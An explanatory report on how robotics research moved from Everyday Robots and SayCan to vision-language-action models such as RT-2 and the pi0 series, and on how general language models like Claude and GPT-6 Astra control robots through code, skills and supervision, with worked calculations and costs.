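On 20 January 2023, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 6% of its workforce. *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs* (Wessling, 2023) reports that Everyday Robots was one of the few projects Alphabet disbanded as part of the cuts. A spokeswoman said that some of the technology and part of the team would move to Google's existing robotics research. X's *Everyday Robots* labels the project "Graduated to Google" and says that the hardware is still used for research. The team had been working on a robot that could fetch food when someone said they were hungry, but *Alphabet's layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* (Morris, 2023) reports that this was far from ready for consumers.

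### Was robotics too hard?

There is evidence that robotics was too hard, at least for the methods and budgets of the time. OpenAI's robotic hand kept breaking and could rarely solve a Rubik's Cube from the hardest scramble. In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021), the AI researcher Julian Togelius argues that physical robots are poorly suited to methods that need huge numbers of attempts, because they are slow, expensive and prone to breaking. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that robotics had several unsolved problems at once, and that OpenAI preferred fields with one or two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the early robotics work premature, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI takes another shot at building robots*.

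OpenAI had a limited number of researchers and a better use for them, so it could have dropped robotics even if the hand had worked twice as well. Calling the work "premature" was therefore different from calling it "too hard". OpenAI started a new robotics team in 2024 and merged it into its wider research and product groups in 2026 (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

There is less evidence that Alphabet moved the money to something more promising. It was cutting costs across the company, and it has not said that the robots' budget went to language models. It gave up an expensive attempt to turn the robots into a product but kept much of the research. Like Willow Garage, Everyday Robots had depended on a single funder.

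The remaining explanation, that the methods were sound and only the data was missing, is partly right for OpenAI's hand. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls reinforcement learning in simulation the "workhorse" for turning objects in the hand and traces this line of research back to OpenAI's block and cube. But the technique did not produce a robot that could do many different tasks, and Zaremba had already decided that learning from human examples was better for that purpose.

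Google's researchers were by then collecting such examples. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that people used 13 of the Everyday Robots machines to record about 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months. RT-1 was a fairly small model that learned to control the robot from these recordings. Its successor, RT-2, appeared in July 2023, a few months after the closure, and used the same kind of robot (*Foundation Models in Robotics*, 2023). RT-2 learned from the same demonstrations, but it started from a far larger model that had already learned from text and images on the internet (Lee, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, 2026). It could follow instructions about things that appeared nowhere in the robot data. Five Google roboticists later left to co-found Physical Intelligence.

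RT-2 improved on RT-1 mostly because of its pre-training and greater size, which supports Zaremba's point about pre-training more than the idea that robots just needed more robot data. Google also achieved this improvement on hardware that Alphabet had just stopped trying to turn into a product.

It was still unclear how much robot data a reliable general-purpose robot would need. At the rate of the RT-1 recordings, 100 robots, the size of Everyday Robots' fleet, could produce Zaremba's million examples in about 17 months if someone steered each one. In 2024, Brøndmo wrote that training a single network to do more than narrow tasks would take "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots" working in the real world, according to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024). Google's roboticists had disagreed about this approach for years, according to Axios. Some wanted to combine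 learning with hand-written instructions because they expected better results in the short term, while Google's co-founder Larry Page wanted to go straight to a robot that learned everything. RT-2's results suggest that Brøndmo's estimate was too pessimistic about following new instructions, but the experiments did not test whether a robot could do a job reliably enough for someone to pay for it.

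## How are language models trained to output robot movements?

Developers start with a language model that has already learned from text and images on the internet. They then train it on recordings of robots, so that it responds to a camera image and an instruction with a movement instead of a sentence. The result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Google built the first one, RT-2, in 2023. It handled unfamiliar objects much better than earlier robot policies, but it was slow, and its internet training taught it no new motions. Newer models control robots more smoothly, work in unfamiliar homes and improve with practice, and some also learn by predicting video.

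### SayCan and ready-made skills

Google's first attempt left the movements to other software. In 2022 a language model could describe how to clean up a spill, but it had no information about the robot or the room, so it might suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that couldn't use one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, restricted the language model to a skill library, a set of ready-made movements with names such as "find a sponge". Their system, SayCan, ran on Everyday Robots' one-armed machines and gave every skill two scores:

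- **Usefulness** is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's name as the next step in answering the request.
- **Feasibility** is the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current position. A separate network, which learned by reinforcement learning, estimates this from the camera image.

SayCan multiplied the two scores and ran the skill with the highest product. Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

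| Skill | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 |
| Find an apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

If SayCan used only the language model's scores, it would choose "pick up the sponge", and the robot would grasp at nothing. Multiplying those scores by feasibility puts "find a sponge" first. After the robot finds one, SayCan adds that step to the text and scores every skill again. The feasibility of "pick up the sponge" might now be 0.80, so that skill scores highest. SayCan repeats this process until "done" has the highest score.

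Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests. In a mock kitchen where the robot had practised its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of requests, and the robot completed 74%. Without the feasibility score, correct plans fell to 67%. In a real office kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 81% of requests, but the robot completed only 60%.

The robot completed more requests with a better language model. When Ahn and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM, with a weaker one, the completion rate in the mock kitchen fell from 74% to 61%. But a language model couldn't make up for unreliable skills. When they added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, yet the robot completed only a third of them.

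### PaLM-E and RT-1

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) inserted images and readings from the robot's sensors among the text tokens, so the model could take the scene into account directly. PaLM-E still produced only text, such as "move the blue block to the left". Lee explains that it was too large to run on the robot, so a smaller model on board turned its sentences into movements.

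RT-1, which Google trained on its 130,000 recorded demonstrations, did output arm movements directly. But it had only 35 million parameters, did not start from a language model trained on internet text and images, and did badly with objects it hadn't seen. PaLM-E could identify a wide range of objects but couldn't move an arm.

### RT-2 and action tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches by writing movements as text. It described each movement with eight numbers. One signals whether the task is finished, three give the change in the gripper's position, three the change in its rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. *RT-2* divided the range of every number except the finish signal into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token.

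For example, suppose that the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres in either direction along each axis in one step, and can rotate up to 90 degrees either way. (These ranges are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) The bin number is then:

bin = (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) × 256, rounded down (the maximum value itself goes in the top bin, 255)

To move 3 centimetres forward and 2 centimetres down, turn the wrist 15 degrees and open the gripper fully, the model would need these tokens:

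| Part of the movement | Value | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Finished? | Not yet | 1 |
| Forward or back | +3 cm | 166 |
| Left or right | 0 cm | 128 |
| Up or down | −2 cm | 102 |
| Rotation about the first axis | 0° | 128 |
| Rotation about the second axis | 0° | 128 |
| Rotation about the third axis | +15° | 149 |
| Gripper opening | Fully open | 255 |

The model's whole answer is "1 166 128 102 128 128 149 255". Each position bin is about 0.8 millimetres wide, so rounding loses little precision. The robot makes the movement, the model receives a new camera image, and the process repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one task.

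Because the movements were now text, Google could train the model to predict them the same way it predicts words. The researchers mixed the robot recordings with the original internet data so that the model wouldn't lose what it had learned. During robot tasks, they let the model output only tokens that stood for movements.

They tested two versions of RT-2, built on different language models, against RT-1:

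| Model | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects, easier set | Unfamiliar objects, harder set | Average over unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 92% | 31% | 43% | 32% |
| RT-2, built on PaLI-X | 91% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| RT-2, built on PaLM-E | 93% | 84% | 76% | 62% |

RT-2 was no better than RT-1 at familiar tasks, but about twice as good in unfamiliar conditions. RT-1 did better on the objects labeled harder than on those labeled easier, so the labels may not reflect actual difficulty. The PaLM-E version of RT-2 may have had an advantage because its earlier training included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though without the movements.

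Training on internet data helped RT-2 handle unfamiliar conditions. A 5-billion-parameter version trained without it averaged a 9% success rate in those conditions, compared with 44% for a version of the same size trained with it. RT-2 could also move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who did not appear in the robot recordings.

But Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 learned no new motions from the internet and did poorly at wiping, folding and grasping objects by the handle. It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and chose a movement only one to three times a second. RT-2's successors therefore needed recordings of more kinds of movement and a faster way to produce movements.

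### Pooling data from many robots

Most laboratories could not afford to record as much as Google had, so they pooled their data. In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), 21 institutions combined more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 types of robot.

Training one model on data from different robots is awkward because one robot might have a single arm with seven joints and another might have two arms on a moving base. Physical Intelligence, a company co-founded by former Google roboticists, addressed this in its first model, π0 (pronounced "pi zero"). It represented every robot's movements as a list of 18 numbers, enough for the most complex robot in the data, and filled the unused places with zeros (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*).

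Open datasets made up 9.1% of π0's training mixture. They covered many objects and places, but most recordings showed simple tasks and contained only 2 to 10 movements a second. The company added about 10,000 hours of its own recordings, from seven robot set-ups doing 68 tasks such as folding laundry and assembling boxes.

### Flow matching and smooth movement

RT-2 produced eight tokens, one after another, for each small movement. π0 produces a chunk of 50 movements at once, enough to control a robot for about one second at its maximum rate of 50 movements per second.

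Training a network to output a chunk isn't as simple as asking for the average of the recordings. Suppose a cup stands in front of a plate, and half the recorded demonstrations reach around it to the left and half to the right. The average path goes straight into the cup. Flow matching, the method π0 uses, avoids this by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into one plausible path. Training works as follows:

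1. Take a recorded chunk of movements and a chunk of random numbers of the same size, called noise.
2. Mix them: mixture = t × recording + (1 − t) × noise, where t is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Show the network the mixture, t, the camera images and the instruction. Train it to predict the direction from the noise to the recording, which is recording − noise.

To control the robot, π0 starts with pure noise and repeats this step ten times:

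new chunk = old chunk + 0.1 × predicted direction

Suppose the movement is a single number, the right value is 3 centimetres, and the noise is −1. The direction is 3 − (−1) = 4, so each step adds 0.4, and after ten steps the value is 3. In practice, the network predicts the direction again at every step. Early on, both ways around the cup may be possible, but as the steps remove noise from the chunk, the predictions settle on one.

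The movements are smooth because they are continuous values instead of bins, and because the network computes all 50 together, so each one fits those before and after it. The method is also fast because the 3-billion-parameter language model processes the images only once per chunk, and a much smaller part of the network, with 300 million parameters, does the ten steps.

In 2024, Black and colleagues compared π0 with OpenVLA, a larger model that produced movements as tokens without chunks. π0 had near-perfect scores for folding a flattened T-shirt and clearing an easy table, while OpenVLA struggled, even though both had learned from the same data. π0 trained for longer, but a version with no more training than OpenVLA also outperformed it. Each task had only ten trials. π0 also used both chunks and flow matching, while OpenVLA used neither, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

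Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, still learned from action tokens, in compressed form, during its first phase of training because this was faster. It used flow matching to control the robot.

### Two speeds in one robot

Another way to deal with a slow language model is to have a faster network control the robot between the language model's updates. In Figure's Helix, the language model sends about eight updates a second, and a smaller network chooses 200 movements a second, or about 25 per update. Each update is a list of numbers that summarises the scene and the instruction, rather than a sentence like the ones PaLM-E sent. Figure trained the two networks together, so the content of the list is also learned.

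Google's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, separates the two parts further, running a large model in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot. The system takes about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into a new chunk of movements, but each chunk contains many movements, so the robot can still carry out 50 a second.

Even when a model outputs movements quickly, the robot can react slowly, because it carries out each chunk based on an image taken before the chunk began. It may keep reaching for a cup that someone has just moved. Developers can shorten the delay by having the robot carry out only the first part of each chunk before the model computes another.

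### Unfamiliar homes

π0.5 was a test of the second stage of arrival, working in unfamiliar places. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, used about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots with two arms in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other robots, laboratory tasks and captioned images from the internet.

The model works in two steps, a little like SayCan in a single network. Given "clean the kitchen", it first writes a short instruction such as "pick up the plate", then produces the movements for it. In three homes that were not in the training data, the robots put dishes in the sink, items in drawers and clothes in a laundry basket. Black and colleagues report consistent success, but their scores don't measure how often a robot finished the whole job, because they gave partial credit, with half the dishes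 in the sink counting as about 50%.

A comparison in mock homes gives better evidence of generalisation. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of examples the same. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. It did much worse when data from other robots was left out of its training.

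Brøndmo's estimate that general robots would need thousands or even millions of machines therefore also looks too high for simple tidying. Training in about 100 homes gave the model most of the benefit of training in the test home itself, provided it had also learned from many other sources, but reliability was a separate problem.

### Learning from experience

Imitation alone leaves a model prone to its own mistakes, as it did Gu's planner, and unlikely to become faster than the people it copies. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, added practice, in a process that they call RECAP:

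1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many more time steps the robot needs to finish. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The estimates show which movements helped. If the second network expected 300 more steps and, 50 steps later, expects only 200, the robot has gained 50 steps. If the robot drops a shirt and the estimate rises to 400, it has lost 150.
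4. The researchers label movements that did well enough "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The VLA trains on all of them, with the labels included in its input.
5. At work, the VLA always receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of movement that went with good results.

The VLA can therefore learn from failures without copying them. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robots succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

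These results are much closer to what paid work requires, but a 90% success rate means one box or coffee in ten goes wrong or takes too long. Amin and colleagues also had to specialise the model for each task, and people had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. Each round of practice for box assembly took 960 attempts, 360 of them with human corrections.

### The strongest results of 2026

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) reports that a single general model, without further training for each task, could make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes about as well as specialist models.

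π0.7 extends the idea of labelling good and bad movements. Its training data includes clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts by earlier models, and labels give the speed of each attempt, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. An operator can then ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. The model can also receive a picture of what the scene should look like a moment later, such as a gripper already holding a refrigerator handle. A separate image-generating model draws the picture, which specifies details that "open the fridge door" leaves out.

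With these additions, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. It did as well as expert teleoperators on their first attempts with that robot, though they would presumably have improved with practice. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it hadn't been trained to use, while a person talked it through the steps. The researchers could then train it on those spoken instructions to do the whole task alone. π0.7 could combine motions it had learned into new tasks, which goes beyond RT-2's ability to apply learned motions to new objects.

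The robotics company Generalist got its best results by training on much more data. According to *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026), Generalist's GEN-1 model learned from more than 500,000 hours of physical data, about 50 times as much as π0. Its average success rate on several simple tasks was 99%, up from 64% for the company's previous model. Failures at that rate are rare enough for some paid work, but the tasks were simple, and longer jobs would give the robot more chances to fail.

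GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no retraining. A person performs the task with a pair of hand-held grippers, and the robot tries it with the objects in new positions. In one test, researchers taught the robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat on the table and swept with it. Generalist compares such a demonstration to a reminder, because a few seconds is enough to show the model what to do but not to teach it how to grasp. Li gives no success rate for these one-demonstration tasks.

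Neither company's model is a finished product that customers can use right away. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), developers upload their own data, adapt a model to their task and run it over the internet. Many applications therefore still seem to need task-specific training.

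### World action models

Most VLAs start from a model that learned from text and still images, which contain little information about how things move. A world action model learns to predict both what will happen next and what the robot should do. Developers often start from a video-generating model, which has already learned from huge numbers of clips how cloth folds or a ball rolls. *From World Models to World Action Models (2026)*, a tutorial, describes four ways to connect video to movement:

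- **Make a video, then follow it.** One model generates a video of the task going well, and another works out which movements would produce it.
- **Use the video model's internal calculations.** The policy takes these as input, so the system doesn't have to spend time drawing the video.
- **Produce both together.** A single model generates the future images and the movements.
- **Predict video only in training.** The prediction task improves the policy, which then controls the robot without it.

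Training a model to predict what happens next in a video is attractive mainly because it can use ordinary footage, which doesn't record the motor commands that RT-2 and π0 had to learn from. The model then needs robot recordings only to learn how the robot's movements relate to what happens.

There is some evidence that this helps. According to *WAM-RL* (2026), one such model, DreamZero, does substantially better than conventional VLAs on new tasks and on different robot bodies. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 6-billion-parameter model that predicts colour images, three-dimensional shape and the identity of objects along with the robot's movements. On precise tasks with two arms, it did up to six times as well as the strongest competing models. It also ran faster than π0.5, since it can skip some of its predictions when speed matters more.

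Those multiples don't show that Flex-π is reliable, because a sixfold improvement could mean going from 10% to 60%. Flex-π is also hard to rank against π0.7 or GEN-1.5, because their developers tested them on different tasks and robots.

Video models can produce realistic videos that are physically wrong. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that leading video generators model physics poorly, and that the realism of their videos doesn't indicate how well they model it. *Veo-Act* (2026) finds that robots that follow generated video are particularly sensitive to errors when objects touch. If a hand in the video passes slightly through a cup, a viewer may not notice, but a robot that copies the movement could knock the cup over.

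## How can a language model not built for robots operate one?

A language model can operate a robot without robot training, but it needs software that sends it camera images and sensor readings and turns its answers into movement. This software, which engineers call a harness, sets the control interface, the kind of command the model can give. Current models are far too slow to keep a legged robot upright, so other software usually handles balance while the model chooses where to go and what to pick up.

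### Five control interfaces

In a study for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, connected twelve language models to robots in several ways, mostly in simulation. A model's score depended on the robot's body and the control interface as much as on the model itself. The main interfaces, from low to high level, are:

| Control interface | What the model receives | What it sends | What handles balance and grip |
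|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Images and the robot's position after each movement | Motor forces, or a target for the robot's hand | With motor forces, the model alone; with hand targets, a planner moves the joints and the model chooses when to grip |
| Code control | The task, a list of commands, results of earlier runs | A program | The program and any ready-made controllers it uses |
| Training a policy | The task and the results of training | A scoring formula, a network design and a training schedule | The trained policy |
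| Supervising a VLA | Images and the VLA's proposed movement | Approval, a correction or a new instruction | The VLA, plus a balance controller if the robot has legs |
| Skill library | Images, often a map, and the result of the last skill | The name of a skill and a target | The skills and the balance controller |

### Direct control

In direct control, the language model itself chooses each movement after receiving the latest sensor data. At the lowest level, it sets the force of every motor. Berman and colleagues tried this with a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. No model ever got the robot to stand up from the floor, whether by setting motor forces, writing a program or training a policy.

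Models do better when they only have to say where the robot's hand should go. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works better with hand targets than with joint angles. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, used hand targets to control a simulated two-armed robot:

1. Astra receives pictures from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, along with the measured positions of both arms.
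2. It sends a target position, angle and gripper opening for either hand.
3. A planning program works out how each joint should move to get there.
4. The arm moves for at most 0.8 seconds, then stops, and Astra receives new pictures.

Wang and colleagues added the time limit because the planner occasionally swung an arm all the way across the table, and Astra received no new picture until the swing ended.

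The model also needs feedback about the robot's grip. The original harness reported only the gripper opening that Astra had commanded. In one test, Astra commanded an opening of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the fingers stopped at 0.44 and pressed about equally hard on both sides, which showed that they were holding a tube. Once Wang and colleagues added readings of the actual opening and finger pressure, Astra no longer had to rely on pictures alone to tell whether the gripper had caught anything.

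Astra also has to work out where objects are. In the best version of the harness, it could run short programs, and it used nearly all of them for geometry. To find a tube, it picked a pixel in the head camera's picture and followed the line of sight down to the table:

position = camera position + s × direction of the line of sight

s = (table height − camera height) ÷ vertical part of the direction

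The camera was 1.308 metres up and the table 0.782 metres, so the line had to drop 0.526 metres. The vertical part of its direction was −0.80, so s was about 0.526 / 0.80 = 0.66. The sideways part was −0.347, so the tube was about 0.66 × 0.347 = 0.23 metres to the left of the camera.

Extra information about distance can help a lot. When Wang and colleagues added estimated depth images, the gripper closed on nothing 16 times over 42 attempts, down from 41. Berman and colleagues had found that depth maps made little difference to earlier models, but that a cursor reporting the object and distance at a single point did help. It raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% on one set of tasks. The two studies used different models and displayed depth differently, so it's hard to say which difference explains the disagreement about depth images.

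### Why models are too slow to balance a robot

Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models gave 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds:

83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208

83 ÷ 0.2 = 415

The models were therefore about 200 to 400 times too slow. With reasoning, they were even slower, typically taking 15 to 60 seconds to answer.

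A standing robot is a bit like a pencil balanced on its tip. If its centre of mass is 70 centimetres above the ground, a small uncorrected lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. A lean of a tenth of a degree becomes a fall in less than two seconds, before even the fastest of these models could send its next command.

Researchers get around this by pausing the simulation while the model computes, so their results show what a model could do if it were fast enough. Walking is still hard under these conditions. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot had Astra plan a simulated G1's whole-body movements. Astra had to supply 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for each half-second of movement, and none of its five attempts reached the goal. The last attempt took 2.8 hours to plan 30 seconds of movement, using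 250 calls to the model that averaged about 40 seconds each. A specialised planner reached the goal, taking about 0.08 seconds per plan.

Slow commands are much less of a problem for a fixed arm because it doesn't fall over while it waits. The plate it is reaching for usually stays still, so a late command delays the attempt but doesn't ruin it. Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulation for their arm tests. A stable wheeled base has the same advantage, although any robot can react too late if an object rolls away or slips from its grip.

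Waiting for the model's answers also makes the robot slow. In Wang and colleagues' standard set-up, each attempt took about 68 calls to the model and included at most 20 seconds of movement. Berman and colleagues' models typically took 5 to 15 seconds to answer when they received images and didn't use extended reasoning. At that speed, 68 calls would take about 6 to 17 minutes.

### Code control

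In code control, the language model writes a program that moves the robot. The program can react many times a second, even though the model can't. In Berman and colleagues' tests, several models wrote programs that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability.

Google researchers popularised this approach in 2022 with *Code as Policies*, in which a language model wrote programs from ready-made commands. Some of those commands did much of the job themselves. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the success was due to the model, and gives the example of a single command that stacks objects in order.

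They therefore gave twelve models the same seven simulated tasks with different sets of commands. With high-level commands, lifting a red cube takes only a few lines of code. With low-level commands, the program has to:

1. Find the outline of the cube in the camera image.
2. Combine the outline with depth readings to get the cube's position.
3. Choose a grasp.
4. Calculate the joint angles that put the gripper there.
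5. Close the gripper and lift.

Success rates fell as Fu and colleagues removed the high-level commands. With low-level commands, no model's first program was as reliable as programs by human experts, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. The comparison somewhat favored the experts, who could test and debug their programs first.

Models did better when they could see a program's result and then write another. Adding camera images to this feedback made them worse, but adding a written description of what had changed in the image helped. Fu and colleagues built a system that combined such descriptions with a library of useful functions from earlier successes and generated nine candidate programs at a time. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*.

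Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, found that an ordinary coding agent could operate a simulated robot without any special robot software around it. In their system, FAEA, Claude Opus 4.5 read a simulator's documentation, wrote a script, ran it and revised it until it worked or the model gave up. It solved about 85% or more of the tasks in each of three simulated test sets, averaging between 2 and 26 attempts depending on the difficulty. But it had access to the exact position of every object and could start again after each failure. A robot in a kitchen has neither advantage. FAEA also never inserted a peg into a hole, a task that requires precision of less than a centimetre.

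*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) extended code control to physical robots. Claude Opus 5.5 developed a separate program for each of eight tasks, such as plugging in a charger. It could test a program on the robot, try an idea in simulation, or ask a person to guide the robot's arms through the task. The finished programs ran without the language model and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials. The charger program took 2.6 hours to develop and worked in all 30 of its trials. A version the model refined only in simulation failed every time because the real cameras gave messier images and couldn't measure depth at close range.

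Code control therefore works best for jobs that a robot will repeat many times. It does worse when objects vary, because the program has to cover every case in advance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), Astra wrote a program for a physical two-armed robot, and the program almost always failed on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps. On the harder of two tests, the program succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 90% when Astra controlled the robot directly.

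### Training a policy or supervising a VLA

A language model can also set up reinforcement learning in simulation and use the resulting policy. The policy is fast enough to handle balance, so the language model only has to get the training right. This is hard because it must choose the scoring formula, the network and the training conditions together, and a bad choice may not show up until training ends. On simple problems such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models Berman and colleagues tested did worse with this method than when they wrote a program.

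If a trained VLA already exists, the language model can check the movements it proposes. The Galbot team had the VLA π0.5 propose 50 small steps at a time. Astra either let the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 of them or substituted a short correction. In one set of simulated tasks, about 86% of the steps came from π0.5. In another test, the robot had to stack disks on a peg, and π0.5 proposed releasing a disk still above the stack. Astra lowered the disk until it touched, then handed control back to π0.5 to release it.

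But supervision can also make a robot perform worse. On tasks that the VLA had trained for, every model that Berman and colleagues tested did worse as a supervisor than the VLA did alone. Mythos Preview, their strongest model overall, overrode the VLA too often. On three new tasks that the VLA couldn't do, some of the newer models helped. Supervision is therefore most useful when the VLA can't handle a task alone, provided the language model can detect this.

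### Skill libraries and HomeBody

A language model can also choose from a skill library, as SayCan did. For example, in *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), Astra points to a destination on a map. A planner then finds a route using the A* algorithm, and the G1's walking software follows it. In *CLIFT* (2026), a VLA similarly relies on a separate controller to keep a G1 upright.

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, wanted to know whether a humanoid still needs a VLA if its language model is good enough. The researchers, from Stanford and Caltech, connected Astra directly to five skills on a G1: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer and pick from a drawer. They then put the robot in a kitchen that the system had no data on:

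1. **Explore.** The researchers told the system that it was a kitchen robot and should explore. Astra chose where to look, and the robot recorded video, laser scans and its own joint positions.
2. **Build a map.** Astra turned the recordings into a simulated three-dimensional copy of the kitchen. This copy and the saved images served as its memory of things outside the robot's current view.
3. **Act.** Astra chose a skill and a target, received the result, and chose again.

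In one demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine was out of sight, but Astra found the right drawer from its saved images. The robot hooked the handle with its right hand and walked backward to open the drawer. It took out the medicine, handed it over and threw the carton away with its left hand. In another demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags onto the kitchen island and threw away old milk and juice.

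Astra interpreted the request, remembered the room and put the skills in order. To pick up an object, Astra selected it in the camera image, and the skill worked out the movement and could retry after a failure. HomeBody made some progress on the second stage of arrival, because it needed no training data from that kitchen. But two demonstrations in one kitchen are too few to show how often it would succeed in others, and its five skills don't cover wiping a counter or folding a towel. It was also slow in places, and the video of the robot taking an object out of a drawer is sped up 4 to 14 times.

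### What an attempt costs

Direct control is expensive because the harness usually sends the whole history of the attempt to the model again with every call. If each call adds the same number of tokens, then:

total input tokens = tokens per call × N × (N + 1) ÷ 2

where N is the number of calls. With 68 calls and 1,500 new tokens per call (an invented figure), the total is about 3.5 million tokens. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple it.

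Developers charge less for repeated input, but the cost still adds up. Wang and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University, calculated that each simulated attempt with Astra cost $3.76 to $12.53, depending on the harness. These figures are minimums because they assume the discount for repeated input always applied. The most expensive harness performed best but fully succeeded in only 43% of attempts, so each success cost roughly $29. Toropov, writing for the data company Toloka, put the cost at about $5 per attempt for a physical robot to place an object in a container.

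Supervising a VLA can take fewer tokens than controlling the robot directly. In the Galbot team's comparison, it took 45% fewer, and the saving was not larger because Astra still had to review the movements that π0.5 proposed. The programs in *ACE-CaP-0* need the language model only during development, so the average number of tokens per run falls each time the robot repeats the job.

### Project Fetch

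Before a model can use any of these interfaces, someone has to connect it to the robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test of this, in which eight employees, none of them robotics experts, were randomly divided into two teams of four. Each team had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude.

The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team had rejected the easiest connection method because of wrong information online, and eventually needed a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own. Claude Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, couldn't do the tasks without people and got stuck connecting to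 the robot.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reran most of the tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
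| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 19 times as fast as the faster team, and it wrote about a tenth as much code.

This is good evidence that models have become much better at robot engineering. In ten months, Claude went from being unable to connect to an unfamiliar robot to doing so in minutes. The exact ratio is less informative because there were only two human teams, both new to robotics.

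The results are much weaker evidence of physical skill. None of the tasks required Claude to control the robot's legs, because the robot could already walk, and Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. People using a hand-held controller had managed this after some practice by watching where the ball went and adjusting. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task.

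Connecting language models to robots quickly could still greatly affect how fast robots spread. Developers now usually adapt a model to each type of robot, which is slow. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026) argues that a "robot-use agent", a language model that operates a robot as a tool, could run in a data centre and control any robot with an internet connection, perhaps after only a software update. Every improvement to the model would then reach all of those robots at once. He concedes that language models are still slower and less reliable than dedicated robot software, and that hackers might exploit the connection. A better language model also wouldn't give a robot more capable hands, and his argument is strongest for wheeled robots, fixed arms, and legged robots that already have good walking software.

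## How well do general-purpose language models control robots in tests?

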